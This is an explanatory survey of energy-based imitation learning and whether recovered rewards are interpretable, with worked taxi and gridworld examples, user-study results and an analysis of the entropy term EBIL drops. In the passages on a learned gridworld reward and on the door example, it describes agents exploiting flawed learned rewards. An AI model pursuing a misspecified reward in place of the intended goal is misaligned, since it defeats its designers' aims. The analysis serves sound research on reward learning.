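# Energy functions as rewards in imitation learning: whether they are interpretable and how to test what they recover

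## Background: imitation, rewards and energy functions

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a behaviour from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver or an already trained controller, without anyone scoring the program's attempts. One family of methods fits an energy function to the recordings. This function assigns low values to data like the expert's and high values to other data, and the methods use the negative energy as a reward for training a new learner. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2021) says that its method of this kind recovers "meaningful and interpretative reward signals". Whether this claim can be true depends on what energies and rewards are and how far they coincide.

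### States, actions and demonstrations

For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a founding study in the field, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh. The traces covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, and the researchers fitted them to a map of over 300,000 road segments. In their model, the state is the road segment the cab is on, and an action is the choice of turn at the next junction. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, such as turning left 80% of the time and going straight on 20% of the time at a particular junction. The dynamics are the rule for which state follows a given state and action. They are deterministic on a road map, where the same left turn always leads to the same street, but partly random for a robot on a slippery floor. The demonstrations are the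 recorded trips, each a trajectory of states and actions with no record of what the driver wanted.

A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each step. For a cab, it might be minus the minutes spent on a road segment, with a further deduction for tolls. The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards, and reinforcement learning searches, usually by trial and error, for a policy with the highest expected return. Most methods also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a minute lost ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a minute lost now.

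Discounting also enters the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = Σₜ γ^t · P(the pair at step t is (s,a), under π)

Suppose half of a driver's trips cross a certain bridge, always two steps after the start. With γ = 0.9, the bridge has an occupancy of 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.4. In a task without a fixed end, the occupancies of all state-action pairs sum to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying them by 1 − γ gives a probability distribution. The expected return is the sum of each pair's reward times its occupancy. A pair's occupancy is the occupancy of its state times π(a|s), so it depends on both the driver's choices and the layout of the roads. A bridge can have a high occupancy because drivers like it or because it is the only way across the river.

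### Copying the expert, and why errors compound

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to use the recordings, and it involves no reward. It treats imitation as supervised learning, with the state as input and the expert's action as the correct answer, and fits the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely.

The weakness is that the learner trains only on states from the expert's trips, but at run time its own choices determine the states it reaches. After one wrong turn the cab is on a street that no demonstration covers, where another wrong turn is more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound: a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. The T is squared because each of the T steps carries a chance ε of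 leaving the streets the demonstrations cover, and each departure can cause mistakes at every remaining step. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 25 mistakes, compared with half a mistake if errors did not lead to more errors. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the learner's policy, collects the expert's action for the states it reaches, and adds these to the training data.

Later work has improved on the quadratic bound in some settings and found much faster error growth in others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that with the logarithmic loss, a deterministic expert and a policy that shares its parameters across time steps, the shortfall in return grows only linearly with the number of steps. It does not grow at all if the total reward of a trip has a fixed range. Their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game also showed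 no growth. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems with continuous actions, such as a steering angle instead of a choice of turn. In these problems, every smooth, deterministic imitator that learns from expert data alone ends up with an error exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's states, even though the physical system damps small disturbances by itself. Since the walking robot also has continuous actions, the exponential result seems to describe the worst case rather than the typical one. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential error, and sufficiently spread-out demonstrations remove the problem even for plain cloning.

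The exponential bound also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner never interacts with the environment. A reward alone therefore doesn't prevent compounding errors. It helps because the learner can use it to practise in the environment, where it reaches the states its own mistakes lead to and learns which actions earn high reward there.

### Why one might want a reward as well as a policy

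Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which observed behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had two uses in mind, teaching a machine by example and finding out what a natural system optimises. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their view that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a practical motive, which is that a goal is often easier to state than the steps towards it but can still be hard to write as a formula. Even inserting a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial reward when the only input is camera images.

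The most common motive for recovering a reward is transfer. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) contrast a cloned policy, which depends on the dynamics of its training environment, with a reward, which can in principle carry over to new dynamics. For example, if the city closes the bridge, a policy that sends every cab right, onto the bridge, is useless at that junction, but a reward based on minutes and tolls still ranks the detours. A recovered reward may not transfer, however, because many rewards fit the same trips, including one that is zero everywhere and makes every route optimal.

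### Energy-based models

An energy-based model describes a probability distribution by means of a function E(x), the energy:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

The term "energy" comes from statistical physics, where low-energy configurations of atoms are more probable. The normaliser Z, or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. The energy function E can be almost any function, such as a neural network, provided the integral that defines Z is finite.

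Take the speeds of cabs on one street, and let them follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 30 mph and a standard deviation of 2. The density is

p(x) = exp(−(x − 30)²/8) / 5.01

so one can read off the energy, E(x) = (x − 30)²/8, and the normaliser, Z = 2√(2π) ≈ 5.01. Taking minus the logarithm of the density gives −log p(x) = E(x) + 1.61, since log 5.01 ≈ 1.61. At 30 mph the energy is 0 and the negative log-density 1.61; at 34 mph they are 2 and 3.61. The gap is the same at every speed, and this is the sense in which the energy is the negative log-density up to a constant. Nor does the constant have any meaning of its own. Adding 5 to the energy everywhere shrinks Z by a factor of e⁵ and leaves the distribution exactly as it was.

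In one dimension, a computer can find Z by summing exp(−E(x)) over a grid. With 20 coordinates, a modest number for a robot's joint angles, velocities and motor commands, a grid with 100 values per coordinate has 10⁴⁰ points, which is too many to sum. Training still needs Z because the log-probability of a data point is −E(x) − log Z, and without the second term, lowering the energy everywhere would improve the fit indefinitely. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes the common solution, which is to estimate Z from samples of the model during training. But samplers can take arbitrarily long when the distribution has several separate peaks, and a peak that approximate sampling never finds can keep a wrongly low energy.

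Some quantities can be computed without Z. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference in energy. For the cabs, 30 mph is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as 34 mph. The score, the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x, equals minus the gradient of the energy, because log Z does not depend on x. For the cabs, the score is −(x − 30)/4, which points towards 30 from either side.

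### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning always has an optimal policy that picks a single best action in every state, which is a poor description of real drivers. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for random choice. In the notation of Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, the policy maximises the expected sum of

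r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s))

over all steps. The entropy H is the average of −log π(a|s). It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. The temperature α sets the rate of exchange between reward and randomness.

The solution uses two functions defined in terms of each other. The soft Q-value, Q(s,a), is the worth of taking action a in state s. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. The soft value, V(s), is the worth of being in state s.

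Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(next state)]

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. In each state, the policy is therefore an energy-based model over actions, with energy −Q/α and log-normaliser V/α. The difference Q − V is the soft advantage, which equals α log π(a|s) and so cannot exceed zero when the set of actions is finite. By contrast, the ordinary advantage in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares an action with the average in its state, so it is positive for better-than-average actions.

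Suppose a driver at a junction can take the motorway or a local road, and the reward is minus the minutes spent, without discounting. The slip road to the motorway takes 3 minutes and leads to a state worth −17; the local road takes 1 minute and leads to a state worth −21. The soft Q-values are therefore −20 and −22. At α = 1, the soft value of the junction is −19.87, slightly higher than the better Q-value because it includes a bonus for randomising between the roads. The policy takes the motorway 88% of the time at α = 1 and 62% at α = 4. As α approaches zero, this share approaches 100% and the soft value approaches the larger Q-value. The reward and the soft Q-value rank the two actions in opposite orders. The local road has the higher reward because its first step is quicker, but the driver mostly avoids it. The driver's choices directly reveal Q − V, which takes the whole future into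 account, rather than the immediate reward r.

### From route choice to adversarial training

The taxi study introduced energies to IRL. Drivers rarely behave optimally under any simple reward, and many distributions over routes match the recorded amounts of motorway, side street and left turn. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which favours some routes over others only as far as the data require. With deterministic dynamics, the probability of a trajectory is exp(sum of its rewards)/Z, so the total reward of a route is its negative energy. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by e. On trips held back from training, the model's predicted routes matched 78.79% of the distance the drivers covered, against 72.38% for the fastest route by estimated travel time. Gleave and Toyer explain that the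 formula fails when the dynamics are random, because it gives a high probability to a gamble with one very good outcome, as if the driver could choose the outcome as well as the action. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, conditions each choice only on what the driver knows at the time, and yields the soft policy above with α = 1.

On a road map dynamic programming can compute Z, but for a robot with unknown dynamics it cannot. Guided cost learning, a method from 2016, instead trains a policy q alongside the cost c (the negative of the reward) and estimates Z from the trajectories that q produces. Finn and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to training a certain generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample is real. The equivalence requires the discriminator to have the form

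D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), where p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z

for a trajectory τ. Training D then changes the cost exactly as maximum-entropy IRL would, and the generator's loss is the expected cost minus the entropy, up to a constant, which is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with −c as the reward. The restriction on D is what makes the cost available at the end. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a well-known relative of the method, leaves the discriminator unconstrained, and there, Finn and colleagues note, one cannot recover the cost. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*, came to a related result for adversarial training in general. If the generator receives an entropy bonus, the optimal cost equals −log p(x) plus a constant wherever the data have positive probability; if it receives no bonus, the optimal cost is flat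 across the data. Outside the data the optimum leaves part of the cost undetermined.

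## What "interpretable" and "meaningful" can mean for a recovered reward

Liu and colleagues write that their method recovers "meaningful and interpretative reward signals". Their evidence is mainly a plot of the reward and the resulting policy in a one-dimensional environment, and the performance of policies trained on the reward in simulated control tasks. The plot is evidence about whether a person can read the reward, and the performance is evidence about whether a learner can train on it. Neither would establish that the reward is what the expert was pursuing, although a reader could easily take the claim that way. The phrase covers at least five properties a reward may have: being legible, correctly ordered, usable, faithful or transferable. A reward can have one of these without another.

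### Five properties

A cab driver's true reward might be minus the number of minutes a trip takes, and a program might recover a reward from the driver's trips.

The recovered reward is legible if people who have seen it, or an explanation of it, are better at predicting which behaviour it favours than people who have not. Testing this requires a study with people, and the result applies only to the people studied and the way the reward was presented. A reward of +1 for every toll booth passed is very legible, but it misrepresents the driver's goal because it ranks a cab that crosses the same toll bridge all day above one that goes straight to the destination.

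Correct ordering means that, of any two trips between the same two points, the one with the higher true total also gets the higher recovered total. One can test this by computing both totals for a set of trips and comparing the rankings, but the result covers only the trips in that set. Even a perfect ranking is not enough for training when outcomes are random. For example, a recovered reward that arrives at the end of the trip and equals minus the square root of the minutes taken ranks every pair of trips correctly. If the bridge takes 10 or 40 minutes with equal probability and the tunnel always takes 24, the driver prefers the tunnel because the bridge averages 25. But the recovered reward is −4.90 for the tunnel and averages −4.74 for the bridge, so a learner trained on it takes the bridge.

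A reward is usable if a new policy trained on it, in the same environment as the demonstrations, does about as well as the expert under the true reward. The test is to train such a policy and score it. To pass, the reward must rank the best behaviour first, but the rest of its ranking can be badly wrong. For example, a reward could be −1 for each junction where the cab departs from the driver's usual choice, and 0 otherwise. The best policy under this reward copies the driver exactly. But the reward ranks a route with one wrong turn into a half-hour traffic jam (−1) above a route through side streets that departs three times and loses only a minute (−3).

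Faithfulness is stricter and requires the recovered reward to equal the true one up to changes that leave the best behaviour the same in every environment. Such changes include multiplying by a positive constant and potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) for any function Φ of the state. Without discounting, the added terms cancel along a trip and leave Φ(destination) − Φ(start), which is the same for every route. Testing for faithfulness means comparing the two rewards numerically, so it requires a task where the true reward is known. A faithful reward can still be hard to read. For example, if Φ is a random number between −100 and 100 for each street, a map of the shaped reward looks like noise, with large bonuses for entering some streets. A person reading it would have to work out that leaving a street cancels the bonus for entering it.

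Finally, a reward is transferable if a policy trained on it in a changed environment earns about as much true reward as a policy trained there on the true reward itself. A claim of transferability is meaningful only if it specifies which changes it covers. If traffic in the driver's city moves at 30 mph everywhere, minus the miles driven is a transferable reward for any pattern of bridge closures. It is not faithful, though, because it fails once the city opens a motorway that makes the longer route quicker. So a transferable reward need not be faithful, but a faithful reward transfers to any dynamics, as long as the learner can optimise it.

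### Whether a reward is easier to understand than a policy

Legibility matters most to someone who wants to check a reward before training anything on it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue that the reward may be a better object to check than the policy. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict the turns but can predict the destination, which is much simpler to describe than the route. They expect this gap in complexity to widen, since the complexity of human objectives should stay constant or grow slowly while more capable agents pursue them by more complicated means. Mistakes in reward learning may therefore be easier to find in the reward than in the policy. They add that policies still need study, because training can produce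 a policy that falls short of the reward's objective, and that human objectives are themselves too complicated to write down by hand.

The argument concerns objectives, however, and a recovered reward is a fitted function, usually a neural network. Even if the driver's goal is simple, the network is simple to read only if it computes that goal in a form people can follow. An experiment in the same paper shows how this condition can fail. In a small gridworld, an agent earned 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from images. The network behaved roughly as if the rule were "output 0 if a goal block is visible, otherwise 1", which gives the same answers in that environment because an agent standing on the goal hides it. When the researchers deleted the goal from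 the image, the output was close to 1, as this rule implies. But the rule only approximates the network, because when they added many goals, the output was a large negative number instead of 0.

Policies trained on this network nevertheless earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, both in the original gridworld and in a version with two goals. The learned reward was therefore usable for training and transferred to that one variant, even though it was not faithful to the true reward. Michaud and colleagues also describe a change that would make it fail, which is to add an object that removes every goal block when the agent reaches it. An agent following the learned reward would go to this object and earn a true return of zero.

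That network's task was easy because it was trained on the true reward values. A method that learns only from demonstrations has no such labels. Demonstrations most directly reveal the soft advantage, which already accounts for the consequences of each action. If the recovered function is closer to the soft advantage than to the reward, it contains the street map again and may be no simpler than the policy. The argument from simplicity is a fair reason to look at rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular recovered reward will be simple.

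### What people learn from explanations of a reward

A person who knows an agent's objective may still be unable to say what the agent will do. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) note that someone who sees every feature of a reward and its weight may still fail to turn them into a plan. They therefore proposed four ways to measure understanding: people describe in their own words how the robot decides, select and weight the relevant features from a list, choose the best of several trajectories, or demonstrate the trajectory they think is optimal. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) later studied how closely a person's reward function matches a machine's, and found that such measures fall into two groups. The first tests agreement on features and weights and the second tests agreement on behaviour, so a reward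 could be legible in the first sense only.

Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of ways to explain a reward to people. As the number of features in the reward increased, people understood it less and their mental workload rose. Showing people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity. Merging features into coarser groups was the next best approach, and it also lowered workload when the reward was complex.

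*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) reports two experiments on how such merging affects people's understanding of a reward. In the first, 51 participants saw heat maps that divided a 5×5 grid of rewards into between one and eight regions. They then ranked features by importance and drew the best route they could, which the researchers scored from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best. People did worse when the map was a less accurate guide to the reward of each square. The correlations between inaccuracy and performance were −0.97 and −0.83 for the ranking, under two different reward functions, and −0.63 and −0.68 for the route. In the second experiment, 47 participants saw rewards attached to colours on a chart and had to plan a route through a separate grid of coloured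 samples. Inaccuracy still made rankings worse (−0.47 and −0.40), but its correlation with route quality was weak and not significant. The researchers suggest that some people may have found the best route by guessing and that others may have struggled to carry the colours over to the grid. If the second explanation is right, a one-dimensional plot like Liu and colleagues' is close to the most favourable case, because it shows the reward and the behaviour on the same axis, which is not possible for a robot with 20 joint angles and velocities.

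Those studies explained rewards that the researchers had written themselves. The results are worse for agents controlled by neural networks. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pacman on four rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 participants explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to pick each agent's goal from these four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

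| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar position during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map of the screen areas that influence its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose lives, the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. Participants felt they understood the descriptions of the next action nearly as well as the videos, but they got about half as many answers right with the descriptions. So a person's impression that a reward is meaningful is weak evidence that they can tell which behaviour it rewards.

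More explanation does not always help either. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) studied 124 people and an agent playing a strategy game. Participants' understanding improved significantly only when they saw both saliency maps and bars that split the predicted reward by type. In a longer account, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues report that this combination was mentally taxing, and that in some situations the people who saw it predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

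Two studies are closer to recovered rewards because people supplied the demonstrations. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) had 26 participants teach a simulated robot to reach goals in a grid, and used maximum-entropy IRL to infer a reward. Some participants watched five sample runs of the resulting policy after each round of teaching. By the end, they correctly predicted the robot's next action in 4.0 cases out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the others, and its final destination in 4.8, compared with 3.9. They did not rate their own understanding higher than the others did. However, they had learned to predict the policy, since they never saw the reward.

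Watching a policy may not be enough to find out what is wrong with its reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. The arm had to keep the mug upright, low, and away from a laptop and from people, but the initial demonstrations had neglected one of these objectives. Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot act on its current reward, and after reading a sentence that named the neglected objective. Participants often misidentified the neglected objective after watching the robot. On average, trajectories chosen using the new reward scored 0.021 higher than before on a normalised scale of true reward when participants had read the sentence, but 0.016 lower when they had watched the robot and 0.018 lower when they had no guidance.

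This gives Michaud and colleagues' argument some limited support, since people learned something from a statement about the reward that they had missed in the behaviour. However, the sentence always named the correct objective, and the learning algorithm assumed that participants had attended to that objective only when they had read the sentence. When the researchers made the same assumption in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, people chose between pairs of trajectories instead of giving new demonstrations, and naming the uncertain features again significantly improved the recovered reward.

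Both robot-arm studies used rewards that were weighted sums of features with ordinary names, such as distance to the laptop. An energy network that takes in raw joint angles has no such features. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) tried to explain a reward without relying on named features. They used adversarial IRL to recover a neural-network reward in a simulated burning building, then explained it through pairs of short trajectories that start from the same state, each labelled with its average reward. They define understanding as the ability to predict the average reward of unseen trajectories. The pairs improved these predictions but did not make them accurate. A second neural network, standing in for a person, made the predictions, so the result shows that the pairs contain information about the reward,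 but not whether people could extract it.

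## Using the energy of expert data as a reward

How a method constructs a reward partly determines which of these properties the reward has. Liu and colleagues' Energy-Based Imitation Learning (EBIL) fits an energy function to the expert's state-action pairs, then trains a new policy by rewarding it for low energy. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) classifies EBIL as a surrogate-reward method and distinguishes it from methods that use an energy function to select actions directly.

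EBIL's main attraction is that it learns the reward and the policy in two separate stages. Guided cost learning has to alternate between updating the cost and the policy because it needs the policy's trajectories to estimate Z. Liu and colleagues reason that this alternation is unnecessary if the energy can be learned without Z. They can then train the energy on the demonstrations, freeze it, and run reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. In adversarial training, the reward changes whenever the policy does, which often makes training unstable.

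### From demonstrations to a fixed reward

EBIL treats each state-action pair in the demonstrations as a single vector x and learns its energy by denoising score matching. One adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x, which gives a noised point y, and then tries to guess x from y. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is

best guess of x = y + σ² ∇log p(y)

where p is the density of the noised points. Since the score ∇log p(y) equals −∇E(y), one can train a network E by making its guesses as accurate as possible. The loss is

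L = Σ ‖x − y + σ² ∇E(y)‖²

summed over pairs of clean and noised points. It involves only the slope of the energy, so Z drops out.

Suppose we add noise with σ = 1 to the cab speeds from before, which have a mean of 30 mph and a standard deviation of 2. The noised speeds have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so their energy is (y − 30)²/10, and its slope at 35 mph is 1. The best guess of the true speed behind a noised reading of 35 is then 35 − σ² × 1 = 34. It is lower than the reading because a reading that high probably contains some upward noise. A network that makes the right correction at every reading has the right slope everywhere, so it has the right energy for the noised speeds up to a constant.

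The learned energy describes the noised data, which are more spread out than the originals. For the cabs, the noise reduces the difference in energy between 30 and 34 mph from 2 to 1.6. Liu and colleagues found the method sensitive to σ and used values between 0.01 and 0.1, depending on the task. With so little noise, nearly all the training points lie close to a demonstration, and elsewhere the network extrapolates. The difference in energy between two places is the sum of the slopes along a path between them. So if the demonstrations form two separate clusters with no noised points in between, the loss does not determine which cluster has the lower energy, even if the expert spent 90% of its time in one of them.

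Once the energy is frozen, the reward is

r(s,a) = h(−E(s,a))

where h is an increasing linear function. In theory h makes no difference, but in practice it does. Liu and colleagues end their network with a function that confines the energy to the range from −1 to 1, or from 0 to 1. Energies that differ by at most 2 allow densities to differ by a factor of at most 7.4, so the network compresses the true log-density. The researchers then shift the result and multiply it by a scale factor, which ranged from 1 to 1,000 across their tasks. Multiplying the reward has the same effect as lowering the temperature of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Adding a constant has no effect if every episode has the same length. But if an episode ends when a robot falls over, a positive constant favours staying upright and a negative one favours falling early. Liu and colleagues mention this effect and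 choose h separately for each task, so part of what the policy learns comes from h and not from the demonstrations.

The last step is to train a policy on the frozen reward. A more accurate energy does not always produce a better policy. Liu and colleagues report that the reward can be "sparse" where the expert rarely goes, which leaves a new policy with little to learn from there. On two simulated legged robots, Hopper and Walker2d, they compared energy networks from different stages of training and found that a half-trained network can give a smoother reward and better imitation. For their main benchmark, they trained the energy for 500 to 6,000 epochs, depending on the task. Because the loss did not clearly indicate the energy's quality, they also checked that expert trajectories had lower average energy than random ones. They describe this check as a basic requirement, because it is harder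 to grade behaviour that is already close to the expert's.

### The term that the derivation drops

The theoretical case for EBIL rests on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The aim is to make the learner's occupancy measure ρ_π match the expert's, ρ_E. With both scaled to sum to 1, the divergence is

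KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = Σ ρ_π(s,a) [log ρ_π(s,a) − log ρ_E(s,a)]

If the energy is exact, −log ρ_E(s,a) equals E(s,a) + log Z. Substituting this and splitting the learner's occupancy into ρ_π(s) π(a|s) gives

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = (average energy) − H(π) − H(ρ_π(s)) + log Z

where the average runs over the states and actions that the learner visits. H(π) is the average entropy of its action choices. H(ρ_π(s)) is the entropy of the visited states, which is zero if the learner stays in one state and large if it spreads its time over many.

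Liu and colleagues drop H(ρ_π(s)). With a finite number of states this entropy is never negative, so dropping it can only increase the right-hand side:

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) ≤ (average energy) − H(π) + log Z

Minimising this bound is the same as maximising the average of −E plus the entropy of the actions. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with −E as the reward and a temperature of 1, so any algorithm for that problem can be used.

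However, the gap between the bound and the true divergence equals the dropped entropy, which differs between policies and is largest for those that visit many states. The expert's policy can therefore have a worse bound than a policy that stays in a single common state, even though the expert's true divergence is zero. An appendix to the EBIL paper argues that the expert's policy is optimal for the final objective because that objective is equivalent to the KL divergence, but this equivalence holds only if the dropped entropy is the same for every policy.

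In continuous spaces, even the inequality can fail, because the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of −0.88. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Imitation with Neural Density Models* that in such spaces the entropy of the actions alone is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the entropy of the whole occupancy measure. Most robot benchmarks have continuous states, so EBIL's objective is a heuristic without a guarantee on those benchmarks.

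### What the energy contains

The same split into states and actions, applied to the expert, shows what the reward is made of:

−E(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log ρ_E(s) + constant

The term log π_E(a|s) describes the expert's choices. If it were the whole reward, the objective with its entropy bonus would equal the negative KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states the learner visits. The expert's policy would then get the highest possible score, zero. Any incentive to deviate from the expert's behaviour therefore comes from log ρ_E(s), which measures how often the expert is in a state, whatever the reason.

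Suppose an expert has ten steps to get to a goal. It waits at a door for six steps to let other people through, then spends one step in each of three further states and one at the goal. An energy fitted to the states alone gives a log-density of −0.51 for the door, where the expert spends 0.6 of its time, and −2.30 for each other state, where it spends 0.1. A learner that waits at the door for all ten steps collects a total reward of −5.1. The expert's own path collects six times −0.51 plus four times −2.30, or −12.3.

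An entropy bonus cannot close this gap. If the only choices are to wait or to move, the bonus is at most ln 2, or 0.69, per step and 6.9 in total. Even if the expert's path earned all of it, which would require choosing at random at every step, its total would be −5.3, still below the −5.1 for waiting. The full KL divergence, by contrast, ranks the expert first:

| | Waiting throughout | Expert's path |
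|---|---|---|
| Total reward over ten steps | −5.1 | −12.3 |
| Average energy per step | 0.51 | 1.23 |
| Entropy of visited states (dropped by EBIL) | 0 | 1.23 |
| KL divergence from the expert's states | 0.51 | 0 |

Including actions widens the gap. The expert waits at the door for five steps and leaves on the sixth, so the pair (door, wait) has a frequency of 0.5 and each of the other five pairs has a frequency of 0.1. Waiting throughout now scores −6.9, and the expert's path scores −15.0.

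EBIL and maximum-entropy IRL use different energies, although Liu and colleagues call them "two sides of the same coin" since both end with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on a negative energy. In Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model, a route's total reward is its log-probability, up to a constant, and the route that the expert always takes has the highest total. EBIL's total is the sum of the log-frequencies of individual steps. It ignores the order in which the expert visited the states, so a trajectory that never occurs in the demonstrations can have a higher total than the only one that does.

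Comparing actions within a single state removes the unwanted term. Dividing exp(−E(s,a)) by its sum over all actions in that state cancels log ρ_E(s) and leaves π_E(a|s), the expert's policy. Liu and colleagues mention this shortcut for simple tasks with discrete actions, but Kim and colleagues observe that it is another form of behavioural cloning and does not solve compounding errors.

An experiment in the EBIL paper resembles the door example. An agent moved around a 2D plane, and the researchers used 4,000 hand-designed sample positions in place of demonstrations. The fitted energy reproduced the density of these samples well, but the agent trained on it tended to get stuck, moving back and forth near its starting point. When the researchers added a reward for exploring along the horizontal axis, the agent produced trajectories similar to the samples.

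This could have happened even if the samples were not densest near the start. If they were spread evenly along a path, every point on it would earn the same reward, so moving back and forth would earn as much as travelling to the far end. The dropped entropy of visited states would favour travelling. Poor exploration could also explain the behaviour, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the final behaviour depended on a term that the researchers supplied, so its success is not evidence that the energy alone described the task.

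This problem is worse in some tasks than in others. A running robot repeats the same stride, so it passes through each posture about equally often and has no equivalent of the door. The usual benchmarks of simulated walking and running therefore probably favour EBIL. Tasks with long pauses, or with a brief but essential step such as grasping an object, should be harder.

### Restoring the entropy of visited states

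The obvious repair is to put the missing term back. The exact objective then has the form of a reinforcement learning problem with the reward

log ρ_E(s,a) − log ρ_π(s,a)

which is high where the expert goes more often than the learner. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out two drawbacks of such a reward. It depends on the learner's current policy, so it is valid only for small changes to that policy. And it does not solve the inverse reinforcement learning problem, because a policy that maximises it will in general not match the expert. Once the learner does match the expert, the two logarithms cancel and the reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The paper's own method replaces the learner's distribution with a fixed auxiliary one, which yields a bound on the exact objective.

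Kim and colleagues keep log ρ_E as a fixed reward and add a separate bonus for the entropy of the learner's occupancy measure. Their method, Neural Density Imitation, first fits a density or an energy to the demonstrations, as EBIL does. The difficulty lies in the bonus, because the learner can sample the states it visits but has no formula for their density. Kim and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound on the entropy:

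H(ρ_π) ≥ H(s₀) + (1 + γ) H(π) + γ Σₜ γ^t I(sₜ; sₜ₊₁)

Here H(s₀) is the entropy of the starting state, which the learner cannot change. I(sₜ; sₜ₊₁) is the mutual information between consecutive states, or how much one state helps to predict the next. The bound assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that different actions in a state always lead to different next states, so the two states together determine the action. With finitely many states, the terms come from the fact that the entropy of the next state equals the entropy of the action plus the mutual information.

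In practice, the researchers estimate the mutual information with a fixed formula based on distances. The bonus is higher when two consecutive states are close together, and lower when they resemble many other states in the learner's recorded experience. This encourages the learner to move through varied states in small steps.

Kim and colleagues tested the bonus by varying its weight while training on one demonstration per task. With a weight of zero, the objective contains only the log-density and the entropy of the actions, so it matches EBIL's except for the weight on the entropy. They measured distance from the expert as the KL divergence between the learned policy's action probabilities and the expert's, scaled so that a random policy scores 1.

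| Weight on mutual information | Half-cheetah: true return | Half-cheetah: distance | Humanoid: true return | Humanoid: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,658 | 0.35 | 5,809 | 0.55 |
| 0.005 | 4,511 | 0.17 | 5,305 | 0.12 |
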